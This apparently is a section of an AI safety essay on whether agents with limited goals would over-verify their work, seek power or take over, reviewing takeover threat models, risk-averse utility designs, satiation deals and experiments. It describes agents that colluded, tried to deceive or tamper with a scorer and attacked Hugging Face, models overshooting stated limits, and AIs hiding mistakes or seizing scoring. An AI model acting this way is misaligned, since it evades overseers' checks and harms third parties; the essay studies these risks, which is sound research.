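As Thorstad objected, the power-seeking theorems don't show that agents would pursue power until humanity permanently lost control. Over-verification might lead an agent to go that far. Thorstad describes two ways an agent with other values could do so. It might give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or it might value its own goal so highly that the progress it could make outweighs the harm. The example suggests that the second is unlikely once a limited goal is nearly certain to be met, because so little progress remains. The agent would then disempower humanity only if it were almost completely indifferent to the harm.

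People disagree about whether AI systems will be that indifferent. Russell imagines a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives tumours to everyone alive to test treatments. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, the same aim and asked whether it would do this. It refused, saying that its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm. He argues that systems that understand human morality this well are less likely to pursue a badly stated goal at any cost. But refusing in a conversation didn't make the model any less likely to achieve its goal, so the refusal is only weak evidence about what a system would do when a harmful act would improve its chance of success.

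### Milk as soon as possible

A deadline limits what the agent can use, but not how hard it tries before then. An AI that must have a million paperclips by midnight has no use for a factory that takes ten years to build, but it may spend the whole evening recounting its paperclips. *Superintelligence 12* notes that long-term investment in infrastructure is less valuable than direct work on the task when the time horizon is short or the goal takes few resources to achieve.

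Gallow gives an example with time pressure but no fixed deadline. Sia is a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for her to make herself smarter, develop new technology or hoard resources, because doing so would delay the delivery.

One reply is that the delay matters only until the milk arrives. Afterwards, Sia can't be completely sure that she bought milk or took it to the right house. Checking delays nothing if she got it right, and if she made a mistake, the customer is still waiting, so she should find out and correct it. She could therefore fetch the milk promptly and then turn the Earth into a machine for checking that she had fetched it.

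The reply works for an agent that wants nothing else, but time pressure still affects how she checks. If there is a 0.1% chance that the delivery failed, a look in the customer's fridge might catch 99 out of 100 failures within a minute. That leaves a 1 in 100,000 chance of an undetected failure, and a giant computer to reduce it further might take years to build. If milk that arrives a day late is worth nothing to Sia, she has no reason to build the computer. If she prefers milk after ten years to no milk at all, she still has a very weak reason. "As soon as possible" doesn't specify how quickly a delivery loses value, so it doesn't settle whether she stops.

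### Drastic plans can fail

An agent with a limited goal may refuse to take over the world simply because the attempt might fail. Suppose a modest plan produces a million paperclips with probability 99.9%, while a plan to seize the world's resources succeeds with probability 99%. An agent that wants only a million paperclips picks the modest plan because it is more likely to succeed.

Now suppose the agent wants as many paperclips as possible, and the drastic plan would produce a trillion. The expected value is 999,000 paperclips for the modest plan and 990 billion for the drastic one. This agent would choose the drastic plan even if its chance of success were only 1 in 500,000. A limit on the goal therefore makes a large difference as long as drastic action is risky, even though the limited agent is still a maximiser.

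The same reasoning can make an agent careful in ordinary situations. Soares borrows an example from Russell of a robot that goes to the supermarket for milk and knows that one route is much safer than the other. Even with no fear of death, the robot takes the safer route, because a destroyed robot can't bring back the milk.

The agent with a limited goal rejects the drastic plan only while that plan is more likely to fail than the other. Greater ability doesn't necessarily change which plan is better, because it can improve both.

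| | Modest plan succeeds | Drastic plan succeeds | Limited agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 99.9% | 99% | Modest |
| After improving only at drastic plans | 99.9% | 99.95% | Drastic |
| After improving at both | 99.99% | 99.95% | Modest |

The agent might also carry out the modest plan first and then consider drastic action as a way to check the result. Suppose a successful takeover would let it find and correct every mistake, but a failed one would lead people to destroy the paperclips. If the takeover fails with probability d, the agent has a million paperclips at the end with probability 1 − d. If it does nothing more, that probability is 0.999, so the takeover is worthwhile only if d is below 0.001.

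Safe recounts make this requirement stricter. After ten recounts that each halve the chance of failure, that chance is about one in a million, so the takeover would have to be even less likely to fail. An agent with many easy and harmless ways to check its work therefore has less reason to try a dangerous one.

This protection depends on how the designer words the goal. If the goal is that a million paperclips exist, the agent can lose what it has, but if the goal is to have made a million paperclips, nothing that happens later can undo a success. Under the second wording, a failed takeover doesn't lower the agent's score if it has already succeeded, and a takeover might help if it hasn't. Once the agent runs out of safe ways to check whether it has succeeded, it would try a takeover with any chance of working.

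In his draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow finds that agents with random desires have a slight bias towards acts that leave less to chance, meaning acts that make the whole course of history more predictable. A commenter asked whether such agents would therefore be inclined to eliminate everyone else, since a world without other agents would be easier to predict. Gallow replied that the plan would depend on how people responded to the attack at each stage, which is hard to predict. The plan could therefore leave more to chance even if it led to a perfectly orderly world.

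If a takeover has ten stages and each independently succeeds 99.9% of the time, the whole plan succeeds only about 99% of the time. Someone who expects an agent with a limited paperclip goal to take over has to explain why all those stages together would be more reliable than making paperclips and counting them.

Another commenter objected that Gallow's results leave out the main reason to seek power, which is to be in a better position later. Suppose an agent wants the contents of one of ten boxes, chosen at random. The first box is unlocked, and a single key opens the other nine. The plans "open box 1" and "take the key and open box 7" are equally likely to be what the agent needs. But for nine of the ten possible targets, the agent has to start by taking the key. Gallow compares complete plans in pairs, which can hide that most good plans begin the same way.

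Gallow accepted that more plans begin with gaining power, which makes an agent more likely to start that way, but these plans also tend to be less predictable, and he didn't know which effect would be larger. An agent can reach a limited and easy goal without extra power, just as it can open the unlocked box without the key. It has a reason to seek that power only if it doubts that it has reached the goal.

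### Evidence from current systems

A direct test of over-verification would measure when an AI system stops working on a task it has almost certainly completed, given accurate information about its remaining chance of failure and free resources for reducing that chance. Two recent cases resemble this test, but neither meets all these conditions.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models would respect targets that they could overshoot. They ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times each on every task, for 100 steps per run. In one task, the model had to keep a randomly changing quantity near a target, much as a body regulates its temperature. In a harder version, there were two independent quantities. After each step, the model was told both levels and received a reward that fell if either was too high or too low.

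Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity but often failed with two. They typically did well at first, then began adding more and more of one quantity even though it was already above its target. Three of GPT-4o mini's failed runs ended as follows.

| Run | First quantity, distance above target | Second quantity, distance above target |
|---|---|---|
| Trial 2 | 3 | 131 |
| Trial 4 | 5 | 227 |
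| Trial 6 | 3 | 10,978 |

In trial 6, the model added 15 units of the second quantity at step 31, 20 at step 32 and 25 at step 33. It kept increasing the amount in this way, with a few interruptions, until it was adding 325 units at step 99.

A third task rewarded the model for collecting two goods, with each additional unit of a good earning less than the one before. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided its ten units per step between the two goods, but from step 11 it put all ten into the first. It finished with 1,076 units of that good and 154 of the other. A hint that balance was important helped considerably, though some runs still failed.

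These failures are unlikely to be over-verification. An agent trying to make sure it met its targets would have stayed close to them, but GPT-4o mini moved thousands of units away and lowered its own reward. The model also received the exact levels at every step, so there was no uncertainty about them for extra resources to reduce. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been imitating their own recent actions, which would fit the steady increases of five units, or returning to a habit of maximising learned in training. They didn't test these explanations.

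Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta published excerpts from failed runs to illustrate the patterns but gave no total scores, so the examples don't show how common each failure was. Their two accounts also differ slightly. The paper says that the models neglected the other quantity in the two-target task, while *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* says that this happened only sometimes. The second version fits the three runs in the table better, since all of them ended with the first quantity near its target. The results do show that a language model may exceed a clearly stated limit even when it is rewarded for respecting that limit.

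The other case was an accident that happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. Some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

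Each agent's goal was limited to passing the one task it had received. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible, and the agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. According to Greenblatt (2026), they had a general way to cheat within four hours. Wijk and colleagues believe that the automatic scorer would have accepted the answers this method produced.

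The agents kept going because they wrongly thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. They spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer or tamper with the records it might read, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

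This is much closer to the broom and the cauldron. The agents had limited goals and answers that were already good enough, but they took drastic action because they doubted those answers would count. However, they expected the scorer to reject their answers, so they weren't trying to raise a 99.9% chance of passing. If an agent thought it had a 5% chance, even a satisficer that needed only a 90% chance would have kept working. A mistaken belief about the scorer and great persistence are enough to explain why they continued.

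Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own chance of passing would have had little reason to do this, unless it expected the others to do the same for it. The investigators' account of the agents' motives is uncertain, because they had too many long records to read themselves and relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes.

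The incident is more informative about what restrains an agent when drastic action looks useful. With a score to gain, agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. By contrast, Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o suggested that a language model would let other considerations limit how it pursued its goal.

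## Which ways of stating a limited goal keep the effort limited?

An agent checks its work too much when it values extra certainty and loses nothing by using more resources to get it. A designer who wants the agent to stop can give it less time, penalize it for the resources it uses, let it settle for less than certainty, forbid it to achieve too much, or make further resources almost worthless to it. Each of these five proposals removes one cause of extreme effort but leaves others in place.

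### Deadlines and recurring targets

A deadline removes the reward for anything that would take effect later, as in the earlier example of paperclips due by midnight. But it does little to limit effort unless the goal also limits quantity. Limiting quantity alone also does little, because an agent with no deadline can keep checking forever whether it has produced enough.

| Goal | What expanding before midnight brings | What continuing after midnight brings |
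|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | More paperclips | More paperclips |
| As many as possible by midnight | More paperclips | Nothing |
| A million, at any time | More certainty | More certainty |
| A million by midnight | More certainty | Nothing |

Even with both limits, the agent may do a lot before midnight if it can grow quickly. Suppose it starts with one machine, and each machine can spend an hour either checking the paperclips once or building another machine. If the deadline is n hours away and the agent spends the first k hours building, it can make (n − k) × 2ᵏ checks.

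| Hours until the deadline | Checks if it never builds | Most checks it can make |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 512 |
| 40 | 40 | About 550 billion |

To make the most checks, the agent keeps building until only one or two hours remain. The deadline therefore prevents expansion only if it is at most about two doubling times away, which may leave a fast machine far too little time to do the job. The deadline also gives the agent no reason to clean up, so if it has covered a city with counting machines by midnight, it may leave them running.

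Many ordinary goals recur. Suppose a customer wants a quart of milk every day, and the agent scores 1 for each day on which it delivers one. It gains nothing by delivering a thousand quarts on Monday, since each day's milk must arrive that day. But it gains from anything that makes all later deliveries more reliable.

Suppose an agent has to make a delivery every day, succeeds on 99.9% of days, and counts seizing the dairy industry as a loss of 0.01, where each delivery is worth 1. Seizing the industry to secure a single delivery isn't worth that loss. Over 10,000 days, though, it would prevent ten missed deliveries on average, which is worth a thousand times more than the loss. A dislike of harm that restrains an agent with one limited goal is too weak here, because many limited goals add up to a large one. The designer could use a separate agent for each day and give it credit only for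 that day. This works only as long as each agent is indifferent to the other days.

### A price on effort

A designer can subtract the cost of resources from the agent's score:

score = P(X ≥ T) − c × resources used.

The agent then stops when another unit of resources would add less than c to its chance of success.

The penalty c on each unit of effort doesn't have to be set exactly. Suppose making the paperclips takes 100 units and succeeds with probability 99.9%, and a first recount would take one more unit and raise that probability by 0.0005. If c is between 0.0005 and just under 0.01, the agent makes the paperclips and doesn't recount them. If c is higher, it doesn't make them at all, because the penalty for 100 units would exceed the expected value of success. If c is lower, it makes some recounts and then stops.

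A penalty on resource use fails to limit effort if the designer leaves out a resource that can do the same work. Suppose the agent can recount on its own computer, where recounts are penalized, or on other people's computers, where they aren't. It will do as many recounts as it can, all on other people's computers. The penalty protects the owner's equipment, but the total effort is as large as it would have been without the penalty, and the burden falls on strangers.

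The effect of a penalty on resource use also depends on how the designer measures the resources. If the penalty is based on the electricity bill, stolen electricity incurs no penalty. If it covers only what the agent itself uses, the agent can build a helper that uses the rest. If it covers everything the paperclip factory will ever use, the agent has a reason to make sure that nobody runs the factory again. The designer therefore needs a nearly complete list of what the agent could use or damage, and with such a list could have put those things directly into the goal.

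### Permission to stop

A chance constraint removes the reward for extra certainty. If the agent needs a 99% chance of having enough, a plan with a 99.99% chance is no better than one with a 99% chance. The agent may stop at 99%, but it doesn't have to, because turning the Earth into counting machines would also meet the constraint. Like the expected-value threshold, the constraint provides no way to choose among the plans that meet it.

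The designer can also tell the agent to choose the passing plan that uses the fewest resources. The designer must then list the resources again, but doesn't have to decide how much certainty is worth. But the agent will use any amount of resources to reach 99%. The table compares this rule with a penalty of 0.001 per check for an agent that starts with a 10% chance of failure.

| Chance of failure after n checks | Checks needed for a 99% chance of success | Checks made at a price of 0.001 |
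|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × (1/2)ⁿ | 4 | 6 |
| 0.1/(n + 1) | 9 | 9 |
| 0.02 + 0.08 × (1/2)ⁿ | No number is enough | 6 |

The last row assumes a 2% chance of a fault that these checks can't detect. An agent that loses utility with each check stops after six. An agent that must reach a probability of 99% looks for another way to reach it, which may be drastic. If there is no other way and the agent falls back on maximizing that probability, it checks forever.

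The constraint is therefore least reliable when the agent is pessimistic, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were pessimistic about the scorer. It helps to use both rules, so that the agent stops when it reaches 99% or when the next check isn't worth making. It would then make four, nine and six checks in the three cases.

### A limit on both sides

An expected-value threshold that accepts ten paperclips also accepts a million. A critic of Armstrong's 2011 post suggested adding an upper limit. If the expected number of paperclips must lie between 9 and 11, for example, a plan to fill the universe with them does not qualify.

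Staying within such an interval is harder over a series of decisions, because the agent has to know what to aim for after each surprise. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives an algorithm for this. The agent knows the probability of every result of every act. Each step adds something to a running total, and the process has to end because no situation recurs. The target, called an aspiration, is a range for the expected total.

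The agent first works backwards from the end to find the lowest and highest expected total it could still collect after each act in each situation. It then considers any one of the available acts. If that act's range includes the whole target, the agent can take it. If not, the agent has to balance it with another act.

Suppose the target is 6 to 8 paperclips and the agent wants to take an act that would produce between 10 and 20 on average, depending on what it does later. The agent moves the target up just far enough to fit within that range, to 10 to 12. It then finds an act that would produce too few, such as resting, which would lead to between 0 and 3 on average, and moves the target down to 1 to 3. It chooses between the two acts at random, taking the productive one with probability 5/9 and resting with probability 4/9. The average of the two moved targets, weighted by these probabilities,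 is 6 to 8 again, since 5/9 × 10 + 4/9 × 1 = 6 and 5/9 × 12 + 4/9 × 3 = 8.

After acting, the agent needs a new target for the situation it is in. Suppose its act was equally likely to lead to a well-stocked workshop, where it could make 0 to 20 paperclips, or a poorly stocked one, where it could make 0 to 8. The act's range is the average of these two ranges, 0 to 14. The midpoint of the agent's original target was 7, which is halfway along the act's range, so the agent now aims halfway along the range of whichever workshop it reaches.

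| | Range of possible totals | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent knows the workshop | 0 to 14 | 6 to 8 |
| Well-stocked workshop | 0 to 20 | 9 to 11 |
| Poorly stocked workshop | 0 to 8 | 3 to 5 |

The two new targets again average 6 to 8. If a target were too wide for the new range, the agent would shrink it. The agent repeats both steps until the process ends.

Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total, calculated at the start, lies within the original target, because each new set of targets averages to a value within the previous one and the agent never sets a target it can't reach. The proof assumes that the agent's probabilities are right.

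The interval doesn't guarantee the result of any single run. In the workshop example, the agent ends up with about 10 paperclips or about 4, never 6 to 8, although it could have made exactly 7 in either workshop. The interval also doesn't rule out long shots, since a tiny chance of an enormous number of paperclips can still average 10.

Dima and colleagues suggest choosing acts that keep the variance of the total low, or acts whose own targets are close to the current one. They also illustrate a run in which an agent moves around a five-by-five grid for ten steps while its target gradually narrows to a point. The final point was still inside the original target, which is encouraging but comes from only one run.

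Scoring each outcome as one or zero deals with long shots more directly, because the target then applies to a probability. The algorithm can handle several quantities at once, so the designer can set one target for the chance of having enough and another for the chance of disaster. For example, the designer could require at least a 95% chance of making ten paperclips and at most a 1% chance of hurting anyone. These targets combine a chance constraint with the limit on disaster that helped the doctor choose a treatment. If any plan can meet both over a whole series of decisions, the algorithm will.

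The designer could also set an upper limit on the chance of success, so that excessive checking would break the rule. But if an agent had to keep its chance of success between 95% and 97% and found a method certain to work, it would have to fail on purpose at least 3% of the time.

An expected-value threshold can also become a two-sided target by itself. Suppose the agent in the workshop example has a target of 6 to 14. Because 14 is the most it can expect, this target only requires at least 6. The target's midpoint is 10, five-sevenths of the way along the range of possible expected values. In the well-stocked workshop, keeping the midpoint at five-sevenths moves the target to about 10.3 to 18.3, so the agent no longer accepts an expected 20, the most it could make there. Dima and colleagues note that an agent that starts as a satisficer may avoid maximising in more situations than an ordinary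 satisficer would.

An upper limit restrains the agent only in the quantities it covers. A plan that makes exactly ten paperclips and turns the rest of the universe into something else still meets a target interval for the number of paperclips. The designer can limit several quantities at once. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying ten apples or oranges, in any mixture, for at most one euro each. But if the designer forgets to limit a resource, the agent can use any amount of it, just as it could if the designer forgot to penalize its use.

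The algorithm also lets the agent choose its preferred act at each step, and Dima and colleagues want to use this freedom for safety. The agent could avoid situations where it could make the future very unpredictable, or it could act much as people have acted in similar tasks. Dima and colleagues warn against maximising these measures too, and propose choosing at random, with safer acts more likely, because a random act is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. This resembles quantilization, in which an agent chooses at random from the better options. Their reasoning is plausible only when most available acts are harmless.

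### Making more resources worth less

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes changing how much an AI values resources, without limiting how many it may have. It considers an AI that wants paperclips, which its developers never intended, and that believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. The AI has little to lose by trying, so people might offer it resources to cooperate. But if it values resources in proportion to their quantity, they would have to offer it more than half the universe.

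The proposal is to train AIs so that each additional dollar is worth less to them than the last. The paper's main example is the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay. This is a bounded utility, with a ceiling of 1.

| Wealth | Utility |
|---|---|
| $0 | 0 |
| $100 | 0.632 |
| $394 | 0.981 |
| $1,000 | 0.99995 |
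| Everything | 1 |

Suppose a takeover has a 50% chance of succeeding and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails, and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. Taking over has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while cooperating for $394 has an expected utility of 0.51 × 0.981, which is slightly more than 0.5. The AI therefore prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of everything. If it discounts future income by 10% a year, $394 now is worth about the same to it as a wage of ten cents a day.

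Since $394 already provides 98% of the possible utility, the size of the prize hardly matters and the AI compares the probabilities. If q is the chance of payment and s is the chance of a successful takeover, the AI cooperates when q × u(x) is greater than s. The payment x must therefore be more than

100 × ln[q / (q − s)],

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Chance of payment | Chance of successful takeover | Payment needed |
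|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | $81 |
| 51% | 50% | $393 |
| 99% | 98% | $460 |
| 99% | 98.9% | $690 |
| 99% | 99.9% | No payment is enough |

This AI behaves much like an agent that isn't sure how much is enough and maximises its probability of having enough. Its utility function is the cumulative distribution function of a threshold that averages $100 and is more likely to be low than high. An outsider's bribe would appeal to it as little as taking over would. If it thinks a rival has only a 50% chance of paying, it prefers the developers' $394 even if the rival offers the universe.

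The last row of the table shows where the proposal fails. An AI will take over if it is nearly certain that it can, and more certain of that than of being paid. *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges this, and suggests that people may be able to make deals with earlier and weaker AIs. For a modest payment, such an AI might reveal that its goals are not what its developers intended, or help make its successors safe.

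The utility function also limits only risky effort. The AI still prefers $395 to $394, and if it doesn't mind working, it will work for the extra dollar. *Risk-Averse AIs* makes this point in response to the worry that a well-paid AI would become lazy. Diminishing utility describes which gambles an agent accepts, not how hard it works. People slow down as they get richer because they dislike the effort, which an AI may not. This makes the AI more useful, but it also means that safe ways of gathering more resources, or of checking the ones it has, are as attractive to it as before.

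With this type of utility function, adding the same sum to every outcome never changes which gamble the AI prefers, so getting richer doesn't change its attitude to risk. The paper treats this as a safety feature, because an AI that had saved a million dollars would be no more willing to gamble on a takeover than one with nothing.

### How cautious should the agent be?

The number 0.01 in the utility function determines how cautious the AI is. A smaller number makes the AI more expensive to pay off, while a larger one makes it prefer small, certain gains. For example, a larger number could lead the AI to steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it rather than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

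| Number in the utility function | Payment needed to outbid a 50% chance of takeover | Cooperate for $394 or steal $10? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | $3.9 million | Cooperate |
| 0.01 | $393 | Cooperate |
| 0.1 | $39 | Steal |

As before, the payments are based on the AI seeing a 51% chance of being paid. The switch to stealing comes at about 0.07. A very cautious AI steals for the same reason it doesn't try to take over, because $10 is nearly enough for it and theft is the more reliable way to get something. But developers have a wide range to aim for. Even $3.9 million is only about $1,000 a day, which could be a reasonable wage for an AI doing very valuable work.

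If an AI's utility function has a ceiling but no floor, its aversion to losses is unlimited. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes a hypothetical AI that wants blue paperclips and wants to prevent red ones. A one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red paperclips matters more to it than a near certainty of any number of blue ones. Such an AI has little reason to take over for gain, but it might do so to prevent a disaster.

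According to the paper, a payment would let the AI soften the disaster, which is almost as good for it as preventing it. If 2,000 red paperclips appear and the AI can afford to make 394 blue ones, it avoids about 98% of the utility loss. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this disaster unless the AI takes over. Trying to take over leaves a 10% chance of the full disaster, because the attempt fails half the time. Cooperating leaves a 9.8% chance of the full disaster and a 10.2% chance of the softened one, so the AI narrowly prefers to cooperate.

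The result depends on the AI receiving its pay, and being able to spend it, even in a disaster. To follow an instruction that would multiply a tiny risk of disaster by a thousand, the AI would have to be more than 99.9% sure of both. The paper therefore advises against giving this utility function to an AI whose only aim is to maximise welfare. Such an AI might try to wipe out humanity to rule out an even worse fate.

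Nobody knows whether developers can train this kind of caution reliably. They can train an AI on small gambles with real money, but not on real chances to take over the world. The paper suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. It also cites early experiments in which the caution that language models learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but not perfectly, to extremely high stakes.

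A cautious AI could also make people less alert to the danger. A reckless AI might attempt a takeover early and fail, which would be a clear warning, while a cautious one might accept its wages until it was strong enough to be almost sure of success. But an attempt would probably have to come close to succeeding before it convinced anyone, so it seems unwise to rely on such a warning. An AI that reveals its goals for a payment provides weaker evidence, but at much less risk.

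### Giving the agent what it wants

In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (March 2026), Alex Mallen argues that if an AI wants something that is easy to provide, its developers could provide it. He compares this to how stable societies deal with hunger. Almost anyone would steal if they had no other way to eat, so these societies try to make sure that people can get food honestly.

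His main example is an AI that wants a high score for its work. In training, developers use scores to adjust the AI, and the AI may come to want the score itself. It might then hide its mistakes, or eventually seize control of the scoring. The developers could instead promise nearly the highest score for every task, with a small bonus for good work, as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. If the AI doesn't care whether they later use the version adjusted by those scores, they give up almost nothing by making the promise.

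The promised reward removes most of what the AI could gain by extreme action. Suppose the AI is indifferent between that reward and a 99% chance of getting everything it wants. If it also thinks the developers are 95% likely to keep their promise, it has no reason to attempt a takeover less than about 94% likely to succeed (0.99 × 0.95). It would still value the remaining 1%, so it would be tempted by a safe enough way to get it, just as an agent that is almost certain it has enough paperclips is tempted to count them again. For this reason, Redwood Research doesn't expect the method to work for AIs vastly more powerful than people.

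The developers have to find out what the AI wants before they can provide it. Mallen proposes offering it real choices between a guaranteed reward and a high chance of whatever it wants most among the things they can easily provide, then adjusting the reward until the AI has no preference between the two. When he tried this on Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, it generally denied having preferences. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, and in the other it declined to choose. This is weak evidence that the model wants nothing, because an AI might also deny a preference that it expected its developers to dislike.

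An AI may have some desires that are easy to satisfy and others that are hard. If 90% of its motivation is a wish for high scores and 10% is a wish for power, then once the wish for high scores is satisfied, the wish for power will drive most of what it does. The AI could still lose its guaranteed score if the developers caught it seeking power, so it would be more careful than an AI that wanted only power. Mallen still thinks the greater influence of the wish for power could sometimes be a decisive reason not to satisfy the wish for high scores. He sees the most promise in AIs that mostly want to help and aren't yet able to take over, because a guaranteed score might free them to do honest work on problems where people can't easily check the answers.

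Mallen's readers disagreed most about whether a satisfied AI would still be useful. An AI that already has almost the highest possible score may give up on a difficult program after a few failed tests, instead of trying ten times as it would have before. Developers could train it to work hard again, but the training might also make it care more about the remaining reward, so that a promise that was easy to keep no longer satisfied it. Mallen thinks there might be a fundamental trade-off between safety and trying hard.
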